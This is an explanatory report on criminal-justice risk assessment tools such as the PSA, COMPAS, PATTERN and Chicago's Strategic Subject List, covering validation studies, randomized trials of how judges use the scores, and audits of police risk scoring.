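Pennington County, South Dakota, began using the PSA in 2018, hoping to reduce its jail population. About half of the people in its jail were Native American, though Native Americans make up about 10% of county residents. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) tested the tool on cases from June 2018 to December 2021.

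The researchers started with 20,326 cases but could use only 4,570. They dropped 8,320 because the case was still open and 2,956 because the judge had set bail and the county's data did not show whether the defendant had paid it. Most of the other excluded cases had ended early or lacked information about release. Everyone left in the study had been released on a promise to return to court.

For new arrests, the PSA worked moderately well, with an AUC of 0.63. About 86% of people with the lowest score avoided a new arrest, compared with 50% of people with the highest. For missed court dates, the AUC was only 0.55. These are the shares who came to court:

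| Failure-to-appear score | White defendants | Native American defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 43% |
| 2 | 82% | 56% |
| 3 | 70% | 61% |
| 4 | 67% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 55% |
| 6 | 53% | 60% |

White defendants missed court more often as their scores rose, as the tool predicts. Among Native American defendants, who made up nearly two-thirds of the study, those with the lowest-risk score missed court most often. The AUC, an accuracy measure on which 0.5 equals chance, was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native American defendants. For women of all races it was 0.52, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

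Native American defendants also had higher scores on average, 4.1 compared with 3.1. As a group they missed court more often, but judges could not use the score to predict which of them would. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using the score to set release conditions. They suggested that staff could, at most, use it to decide whom to offer voluntary help with getting to court.

The county's records may have made the score look less accurate than it was. Staff could enter only the first thing that went wrong in a case, so if a defendant was arrested and later missed court, the missed date was not recorded. This would hide some missed dates among people with long criminal records, who tend to have high scores. The data also did not show how long each person had been out of jail, and the pandemic disrupted courts during the study. The study did not test another possible cause,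 which is that state and national databases lack some defendants' missed hearings in tribal courts.

None of this explains a reversal that appears for only one of the two groups. Zottola and colleagues list 12 earlier validations of the PSA, all of which found at least fair overall accuracy in predicting missed court dates, and the Los Angeles validation found excellent accuracy. But the PSA also predicted weakly in Dane County, Wisconsin, so a county can't safely rely on results from elsewhere.

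### COMPAS in the Bernalillo County jail

Staff at the jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, use COMPAS to assess new arrivals within 72 hours and place them in minimum, medium or maximum security. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a January 2026 report marked as a draft, tests whether those categories predict misconduct inside the jail. It does not test how well COMPAS predicts crime after release.

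The study covers 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024. Staff recorded at least one infraction in about 10% of bookings in minimum security, 17% in medium and 27% in maximum, so 73% of maximum-security bookings had no recorded infraction. The most common infraction was disobedience or insubordination.

The AUC was 0.585. It would probably have been higher if the study had used the finer scores behind COMPAS's three categories. But the jail uses the categories to assign housing, so the figure is a fair measure of how accurate COMPAS is for that decision.

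Much of the difference in infractions between categories comes from length of stay. The average stay was 22 days in minimum security and 63 days in maximum, and people who stay longer have more chances to break a rule. Per day in jail, people in maximum security had only 17% more infractions than people in minimum security, and people in medium security had 2% more. The categories did better at predicting whether someone would have any infractions. Among people who stayed 90 days or more, 67% in maximum security had at least one infraction, compared with 40% in minimum security.

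A jail that treated only the maximum category as dangerous would have caught only 9% of the bookings with an infraction. Adding the medium category would have caught 72% of them, but also flagged 57% of the bookings without one. The report suggests that COMPAS may be more useful for finding people who are safe to house with few restrictions. The gain is modest even for that purpose, since 90% of minimum-security bookings had no infraction, compared with 86% of all bookings.

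The outcome measure is also rough, because it includes accusations that the jail later dismissed and depends on what officers noticed and chose to write up. Strict housing might also prevent or provoke some misconduct. The report breaks its results down by age and sex but not by race, and it gives different numbers of dismissed accusations in its text and in one of its tables. It recommends that the jail keep using COMPAS as one part of its classification system. The evidence supports this if the alternative is an officer's hunch, although the study did not test how COMPAS compares with hunches.

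### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the attorney general to build the system that became PATTERN, which sorts federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and to review and validate it every year. The review must compare reoffending among prisoners in the same category and look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups. The attorney general must then change the system to remove any such differences.

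PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested or go back to federal prison within three years of release. A second scale predicts arrest for a violent offence. Men and women have separate tables of points, and prisoners can lower their scores by completing programmes and avoiding misconduct.

A prisoner's risk category affects when he gets out. An eligible prisoner earns ten days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities, or 15 days if he has stayed at minimum or low risk over two assessments. He can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or to start supervised release up to a year early. Medium- and high-risk prisoners can earn credits too, but generally can't use them unless their category falls or a warden makes an exception. A one-point difference in score can therefore keep someone in prison for months longer.

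In a December 2021 review, the Justice Department reported AUCs above 0.70, higher than those of most sentencing tools that Fazel and colleagues examined. But the general scale overpredicted reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, while the violence scale underpredicted it for some minority groups, so no single adjustment could correct both scales.

The department also found mistakes in prisoners' scores. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category. The Bureau of Prisons adopted a revised version of the tool later that year, so these findings describe its early years. Validation studies can miss such mistakes. Researchers who recalculate scores from a database test the tool as its developers designed it, so they can report a high AUC even if the prisons are giving people the wrong scores.

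### Can untrained people do as well?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with members of the public recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, with details such as age and criminal record, and guessed who would reoffend within two years. Their median accuracy was 64%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Faddoul and colleagues. Someone who guessed every time that the defendant would not reoffend would have scored 54%.

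In this study, which critics of COMPAS often cite as proof that the software is no better than a stranger's guess, participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. They could therefore work out how common reoffending was and which facts mattered. Judges seldom get such feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in two later experiments without it, one by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues and the other by Arpita Biswas and colleagues.

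The participants also had an easier task than a judge. They saw a few relevant facts in the same order every time, while a judge must deal with police reports, victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's appearance. Sharad Goel and colleagues, whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, call the participants' predictions "boosted". The descriptions had already picked out facts worth considering, which is part of what a risk tool does for a judge.

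Research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that judges struggle to assess defendants' risk. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to jail low-risk people who faced serious ones. In simulations, following the researchers' model could have cut either pretrial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

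That model was a machine learning system built for research, so its results do not show that the PSA or COMPAS would do as well. Dressel and Farid's finding still holds in part. A few facts about age and criminal record carry most of the predictive information in COMPAS, as Rudin and colleagues also argue. A person who focuses on those facts can predict almost as accurately as COMPAS, but the later experiments suggest that most people need help to do so.

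### California's tool for women

For years, California used a risk tool on women convicted of sex offences, although a state committee said no validated tool for women existed. The California Code of Regulations' *Sex Offender Risk Assessment* requires parole officials to use the Static-99R for men. For women, the corrections department wrote its own tool, the Female Sex Offender Risk Assessment (FSORA). It combined facts such as earlier convictions with aggravating or mitigating factors that the assessor chose case by case.

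Bellucci (2025), in *FSORA flags female sex offenders as 'high risk' without data*, explains that nobody had a better tool because so few women commit a second sex offence that researchers have not been able to gather enough cases to find out what predicts one. The men's tool, the Static-99R, would not have helped. Fazel and colleagues' review includes a study of 739 women that, according to its title, found the tool not valid for them.

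Bellucci, a lawyer, runs the Alliance for Constitutional Sex Offense Laws (ACSOL), which sued the department in July 2025. The suit claimed that the tool was designed for male offenders, according to the Daily Journal's *Prison system ends use of disputed sex offender risk tool for women* (2025). The claim is not quite right, because the department wrote FSORA for women, but Bellucci says the department defended the tool partly by pointing to its similarities with the Static-99R.

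A high-risk label could put a woman on state parole instead of lighter county supervision. It could also bar her from living within half a mile of a school, a restriction that left few places to live and made some people homeless. ACSOL's *CA* (2025), an announcement of the settlement, reports that most women on parole for sex offences had the label. When an outcome is this rare, a tool that labels most of a group high risk will almost certainly be wrong about nearly all of those it labels.

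In November 2025 the department agreed to stop using FSORA at once and to reclassify all the women as low risk within 12 months. It also acknowledged an "absence of validated methods for determining a female's risk category." Nobody has validated the new blanket label either, and it will be wrong about the occasional woman who reoffends. But it fits what researchers know about the group much better than the old scores did, and it doesn't restrict where a woman can live based on an untested prediction.

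## Do the scores change what judges decide?

Risk scores change some of judges' decisions, but usually far fewer than reformers hoped, and the effect often fades. There is less evidence that these changes improve results. A tool helps a court only if it predicts better than the judge, the judge acts on the prediction, and the new decision leads to less crime, fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail.

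### The promise

Much of the hope for bail algorithms comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. In the simulation, using a machine learning model to decide whom to jail in New York City greatly reduced either pretrial failures or the number of people jailed.

An invented example shows where such gains come from. Suppose a court releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime. A model puts the risk of this at 50% for ten of the released people and 20% for ten of the jailed people. If the court jails the first ten and releases the second ten instead, it still releases 80 people, but it should expect nine of them to miss court or commit a crime, 25% fewer than before.

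The simulation depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the court follows the model every time, which no American court does. The second is that the researchers correctly estimated how jailed people would have behaved if released. The third is that judges were trying to prevent the same failures that the model predicts. But a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old so that the teenager can keep his job may have fully understood the risk.

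The simulation therefore estimates how much better a court could do if it left the decision to a good model, not what happens when a judge sees a score.

### Kentucky's judges and the default

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment at bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson compared cases from before and after the law took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

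The effect on who actually left jail was smaller. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the gain could have been 37 percentage points if judges had followed the defaults, but was only 4. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased, according to a summary of Stevenson's study in the 2018 working paper version of *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers.

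A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of a reform caused any change in judges' decisions. The Kentucky law changed several things at once, and the scores predated it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* notes that Kentucky had used some form of pretrial algorithm since 1976.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this history to separate the effect of a risk prediction from the effect of a recommendation. Before June 2011, judges could learn a defendant's risk level but received no recommendation. Afterwards, the law recommended against money bail for anyone with 13 points or fewer out of 24, but not for high-risk defendants, who had 14 or more. Staff calculated the points in the same way throughout, so if judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

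After the law required judges to consider the risk levels, decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to decisions about high-risk defendants. Part of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. To estimate how often judges had already used them, Albright examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. If judges were using the labels, their decisions should have jumped at that cutoff. The jumps before and after the law suggested that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the high-risk cutoff.

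A simpler check produced a similar result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had none of the risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low risk. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points, although judges can hardly have learned anything new about these defendants from it.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendations give judges political cover. Kentucky's judges are elected, and they may be blamed if someone they release commits a violent crime. If the legislature recommended the release, the judge can share the blame. The data fit this theory but do not prove it, since judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law.

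Other research suggests that officials respond to the advice itself. Albright cites a study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied officials' mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were mistakenly high or low affected the sentences judges gave. A wrong score can therefore harm a defendant even when the judge is free to ignore it.

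### Race and the Kentucky recommendation

White defendants gained more from Kentucky's recommendation than Black defendants with the same scores. The 2024 version of Albright's paper reports results for 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. Before the law, judges decided against money bail in about 31% of white defendants' cases and 30% of Black defendants' cases. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

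If judges had followed the recommendation automatically, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges departing from the recommendation.

Most of the racial difference seems to arise because judges in places with more Black defendants changed their habits less for everyone. Only a small part seems to come from individual judges changing their habits more for white defendants than for Black ones. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the figure is above 30%. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

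The data don't show why those judges were slower to change. They may face more competitive elections, have more experience, or have seen more people they released get into trouble. Albright suggests that in more racially mixed places, judges may feel that a recommendation protects them less. A state can give everyone with the same score the same recommendation and still widen a racial gap if the judges who follow the recommendations mostly work where the defendants are white.

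Kentucky also tried taking the decision away from judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. It cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the 0.7-point change in new arrests was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction in detention was much larger than most studies of advisory scores have found. But the programme covered only low-level cases, and it released people automatically rather than advising judges to release them.

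### Virginia and Texas

Judges in Virginia were instead deciding whether to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores. But the study detected no reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

One reason is that judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. According to the 2019 version of the study, they often went easier on young defendants, although youth raises the risk score. If a researcher measures only reoffending, a judge who is lenient because a defendant is young will seem bad at predicting it. This problem could also affect the Kleinberg simulation, but less so, because bail judges are supposed to consider a narrower set of goals.

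The statewide average also does not show the large differences among Virginia's judges. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges' use of the tool varied widely, even though reformers had praised Virginia as a national model. Their survey also found that judges' attitudes were divided. A defendant's chance of benefiting from a low score therefore depended partly on which judge heard the case.

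Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, offers a cleaner test of the effect of introducing scores. On 13 January 2013 the county assigned no research-based scores. The next day it began scoring more than 75% of the people it booked into jail, using Ohio's ORAS-PAT. It had not announced the date, so people could not have timed their arrests around it. Sloan and colleagues could therefore compare defendants booked just before and just after the change, who should have been otherwise alike.

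A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up the points and often recommended release or detention. The judge could then release the defendant without requiring money, set a financial bond or refuse bond. According to Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), the published version of the study, releases on non-financial bond rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Violent crime before trial did not increase, and there was only weak evidence that non-violent crime did.

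The rise in releases and the fall in detention both disappeared within two months. The benefits seem to have gone mainly to poor defendants, which makes sense because people with money could already pay for their release. The study does not establish why the effects disappeared. Judges may have lost interest in the scores, or become more cautious after seeing some of the people they had released get into trouble. A county that evaluated its new tool after six weeks would have seen much better results than one that waited a year.

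### When should a judge overrule the tool?

Overrides are not necessarily harmful, since a judge may know something that the tool leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used such knowledge well. The city was one of the first to adopt a pretrial tool, and its judges often overrode the recommendations for both low- and high-risk defendants.

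The researchers had to separate a judge's skill from her leniency. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will see more failures than one who releases 60%, even if she predicts better. So they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how many failures there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Like Kleinberg's team, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released.

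On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the tool. These judges were similar to their colleagues in politics, demographics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the tool did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

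After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges also became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low risk. The earlier case had almost no bearing on the risk these defendants posed, and the extra detention did not measurably improve the judges' results.

This study is some of the best evidence for the promise of bail tools, since it concerns a tool in daily use and judges who could see its recommendations. It relies on estimates of what jailed people would have done, although the results held up when the researchers used other estimation methods and other definitions of misconduct. It also suggests that requiring judges to follow the tool's recommendations would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court would have to record each judge's overrides and check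 how they turned out to identify the best judges, because it could not identify them by their experience.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, researchers tested the PSA in a randomized trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court used case numbers to divide first-appearance hearings into two equal groups. For one group only, the court commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on the county's decision framework. The researchers then followed the defendants in both groups for two years.

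Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The clearest example concerns defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the second-highest score:

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (release without cash) | 58% | 45% |
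| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Defendants' later behaviour was almost the same in both groups, with new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. There was no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness, so the tool brought neither the benefits the county had hoped for nor any measurable harm.

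Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA was not good enough at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

Cash bail may also have made little difference to how people behaved. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. The other 95% would have behaved the same way regardless. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have helped much, because the commissioner had no useful way to act on it.

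Rough arithmetic supports this second explanation. In an early batch of data from the trial, the PSA increased agreement between its recommendation and the judge's decision by about 6 cases in 100. If only 1 in 20 of those defendants would have behaved differently as a result, the tool would have changed the outcome in about 3 cases in 1,000. A trial would need far more defendants than Dane County has to detect a change that small.

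### Did the PSA make Dane County's decisions more accurate?

A tool could still improve decisions in ways that don't show up in the crime rate, for example by sparing harmless people from cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked for such an improvement in the early data, which cover 1,891 cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without cash who then misbehaved.

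Nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post cash would have behaved without that condition, but random assignment still allows a comparison of the two groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well if released without cash. In one group, the judge releases 50 people without cash who go on to behave well, and in the other, 55. The second group must then have five fewer people who had to post cash needlessly, whatever the unknown number is.

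By this method, the PSA did not improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers also found that automatically following the PSA's recommendation would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made for missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail when it was unnecessary. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also did worse than the judge.

The Dane County study tested something different from Angelova and colleagues, so its results don't necessarily contradict their finding that a tool beat 90% of judges. They held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranked people. In Dane County, the framework recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge deciding alone required it in about 25%. Recommendations harsher than the judge's own decisions will produce more needless bail even if the scores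 behind them are good. The county might have got better results by keeping the PSA and changing the framework, although the weak link between scores and missed court dates suggests that the gain would have been small.

### The Utah trial

A larger trial in Utah tested the same scores in courts that work very differently. Judges in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties make the first bail decision online, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They read the charges, a short sworn statement from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they choose to look up. The researchers randomly chose which defendants' files would include the PSA.

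Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. The trial left out some people whose records from other states Utah's software could not read. In the table, "release" means that the judge did not require cash, and the rates of new criminal activity cover the two years after a case entered the trial:

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Share of cases without PSA | Share of cases with PSA | New criminal activity without PSA | New criminal activity with PSA |
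|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release recommended, judge required cash | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Release not recommended, judge required cash | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

The PSA made judges somewhat more lenient. They released about 18% of defendants without it and 24% with it. When judges were told that the tool recommended release, they still required cash bail in 72% of cases.

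These figures work out to new criminal activity by about 16% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. People who had to post cash were arrested again more often than people who did not, but judges tend to require cash from people they already think are risky, so this difference does not mean that cash bail causes crime.

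The PSA thus had opposite effects in the two places. In Utah, it recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges working alone released fewer than one in five, so it moved them towards leniency. In Dane County, the judge was already more lenient than the recommendations, and at the higher scores the PSA led to more cash bail. Whether the PSA raises or lowers a jail's population therefore depends on the local framework and on how judges were deciding cases before.

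### What the Utah researchers modelled

Imai and colleagues also used the Utah data to estimate whether judges made better decisions with or without the PSA. Unlike the raw comparison, these estimates depend on a statistical model and on value judgements.

Their starting point is a complaint about risk scores in general. A score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him, but says nothing about what he will do if the judge requires cash. They divide defendants into four types:

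- "safe" people, who will not be arrested again under either decision
- "preventable" cases, who will be arrested again only if released without cash
- "backlash" cases, who will be arrested again only if the judge requires cash, perhaps because a stay in jail costs them a job
- "hopeless" cases, who will be arrested again either way

Defendants in the "preventable" and "hopeless" groups can have the same high score, although cash bail would help only with the first group. Imai and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a "triage score" that would take both possible outcomes into account.

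To compare the judges' decisions, the researchers set the harm of a new crime after release at 1 and tried many values for the other harms, including the harm of requiring cash bail and the regret a judge should feel about requiring it unnecessarily. The raw figures allow a rough version of this comparison. The PSA reduced cash bail by about 5 cases in 100. If the small rise in new crime is real, the PSA also led to slightly less than one extra defendant with new criminal activity per 100. In that case, it was worthwhile only if requiring cash bail does more than about a sixth as much harm as a new crime.

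The full model supports the same conclusion. The more harm people think cash bail does, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA, because it made them more lenient. With other values, the ranking can change, or the data may not be enough to determine it. People could therefore look at the same trial and reasonably disagree about whether the PSA worked.

The model's main assumption is that, among defendants with the same information in their files, a judge's choice of bail is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the same papers as the judges. But they had to use a language model to turn the officers' statements into numbers, and it may have missed details that a judge noticed. Arnold Ventures, which funded the PSA, also paid for part of the research.

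### What an average can hide

The early Dane County data show how a tool can change decisions without changing the total. These are the shares of defendants from whom the judge required cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge became more lenient when the PSA recommended a signature bond and harsher when it recommended cash. The two changes almost cancelled out, so a county that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the judge had ignored the PSA. Because of the PSA, a defendant with a bad score may have had to find $500 to go home.

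Averages over several judges can mislead in the same way. If half of a county's judges follow a tool that recommends release and the other half react against it, the county's overall release rate may not change. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that overrides by different judges can also have opposite effects on safety.

Simple agreement rates can make a tool look more influential than it is. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge had seen it and 70% when the judge had not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

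It is also hard to tell whether New York City's Release Assessment changes judges' decisions. The tool recommends release for most defendants, and judges were already releasing most of them before the city adopted it, so a judge who never looked at the form would still agree with it most of the time. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to compare similar cases with and without the tool, or check whether release rates jump between defendants who score just below a cutoff and those who score just above it.

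### How far to trust the trials

Random assignment removes most of the doubts about studies like the one in Kentucky, but it raises new ones because, in both trials, the same judges handled cases with and without the PSA. A judge who sees in half of her cases that a pending charge counts heavily in the score may start to give it more weight in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. The researchers assume that this did not happen. They left out people's repeat arrests to make the assumption safer, but a judge could still apply what she learned from one person's case to another's.

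Supporters of the tools can fairly object that the trials tested a fairly small change. The judges already had access to the defendants' records, which the PSA mostly summarises. New Jersey's reform combined the PSA with a new law that made money bail a last resort, and the trials provide little evidence about a reform of that size. Albright's findings support this objection, since the same Kentucky scores had much more influence once a statute set out how judges should use them.

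The objection also weakens the case for the scores. If the law produces most of the effect, a state could pass the law without buying or building a tool. The Kentucky programme that released people automatically shows how much effect a simple rule can have.

In the early Dane County data, each group had about 945 people, few enough that chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 percentage points in new crime. A trial of that size can rule out a large effect, but not a useful one of one or two points. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't prove that the tool does nothing, though Griffin and colleagues sometimes describe their result that way.

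### Why judges discount the scores

Judges may depart from a score for reasons other than distrust of statistics. In Virginia, they seem to have put leniency toward young people ahead of predicted risk. In Kentucky, elected judges had to consider how the public would see a release that went wrong. A murder by someone on release may make the evening news, but nobody reports it when a man who would have come to court spends three months in jail.

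Judges also seem to use the scores selectively. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically, to manage conflicting pressures from the institutions around them. A score can lend legitimacy to a decision that a judge has to make quickly and may later have to defend. But Esthappan warns that the tools contain measurement errors, so relying on them can also undermine a decision's legitimacy.

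A judge who uses scores in this way may cite a low score when releasing one person and explain away a low score when detaining another. The score then serves mainly to justify the decision, and a more accurate tool would change little. This would help explain why recommendations can influence judges who already have the predictions, and why judges so often return to their old habits.

Training might help with some of these problems. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most informative facts outside the tool, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail the judge is about to set. Nobody has yet shown in an experiment that such training works. Judges also rarely learn how their overrides turned out, so those who would do better by deciding at random usually can't tell.

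## How have police agencies used risk scores, and what did audits find?

Police departments have used risk scores to choose which people to watch and which places to patrol. Auditors of the best-known programmes found stale data, inconsistent selection and little evidence that the scores reduced crime. Chicago and Los Angeles both stopped scoring people in 2019, and the best-known company selling forecasts of where crime would occur closed at the end of 2023.

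Police departments score people without a hearing and usually without telling them, so the people scored can't contest the result as a defendant can before a judge. An officer doesn't need a judge's permission to drive past someone's house or knock on the door, and if an arrest follows, the score may never come up in court. Reporters at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, asked the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers about this for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The association said its members do not learn when crime prediction software has led to charges. The National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of the software playing a part in a case.

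### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's list began as an attempt to predict who would be murdered. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model for the city's police, drawing on research that found homicide victims tend to have social ties to earlier victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

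That version used only two facts about a person, both taken from arrest records. The first was how many people arrested with him later became homicide victims. The second was the same count for people arrested with his fellow arrestees. The model added up these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated how many times greater his risk was than the general public's. For people with many links, the estimate was in the thousands. The developers did not trust estimates that high, so they capped the score at "500+". The city's public data for a later version gives scores from 0 to 500.

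In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers and anyone else who scored 500 or higher, but headquarters staff also added and removed names using their own judgement. District commanders got no specific instructions about what to do next. Seven districts sent officers to find the listed people, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five did some of both. Researchers watched commanders give 48 presentations at crime strategy meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them.

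Saunders and her colleagues compared the listed people with similar people who were not on the list. Over the next year, listed people had more recorded contact with police but were no less likely to be shot or killed. The only other clear difference was in arrests for shootings, with nine among listed people and five in the matched group. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that being on the list made such an arrest 2.9 times as likely, although with so few arrests the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Police told them that after a shooting, officers searched this list of likely victims for suspects.

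That year's murders were hard to predict. Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago were on the list. People on the list were killed at more than 200 times the rate of residents with no criminal record, so the model had identified people in real danger, but more than 99% of them survived the year.

Miles Wernick, who led the work at the institute, defended the approach as unbiased and quantitative. He compared it to the finding that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, even though most smokers never get the disease, in a remark to The Verge quoted by Upturn, a technology policy group. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This prediction is far more useful, but the figure counts shooters and wounded victims as well as deaths, so it can't be compared directly with the first version's record.

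### From 426 people to almost 400,000

The list grew quickly, and by July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, for any offense. It did not score people who had never been arrested, which was a serious gap in a tool meant to find future victims. A man with a gunshot wound and no arrest record had no score, while someone arrested for speeding could have one.

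The model had also changed by its fifth version, which used a person's age at latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the trend in their involvement in crime, and any gang affiliation. It predicted whether they would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months, without distinguishing between the two.

In a programme called custom notification, police used the scores to decide whom to visit with warnings and offers of social services. District commanders could also use the scores to pick repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them. Someone who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges at his next arrest, even if he had no convictions.

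The inspector general called the scores unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who stayed out of trouble for two years kept their old score. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. The model counted every arrest as proof of a crime, including arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges.

Officers also misunderstood who was on the list. The department's own data listed 16% of scored people as confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, although the county sheriff had had access since 2015 and the mayor's office and county prosecutors sometimes received scores too.

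Nobody evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its evaluation of the first, the department replied that it was already using the fifth.

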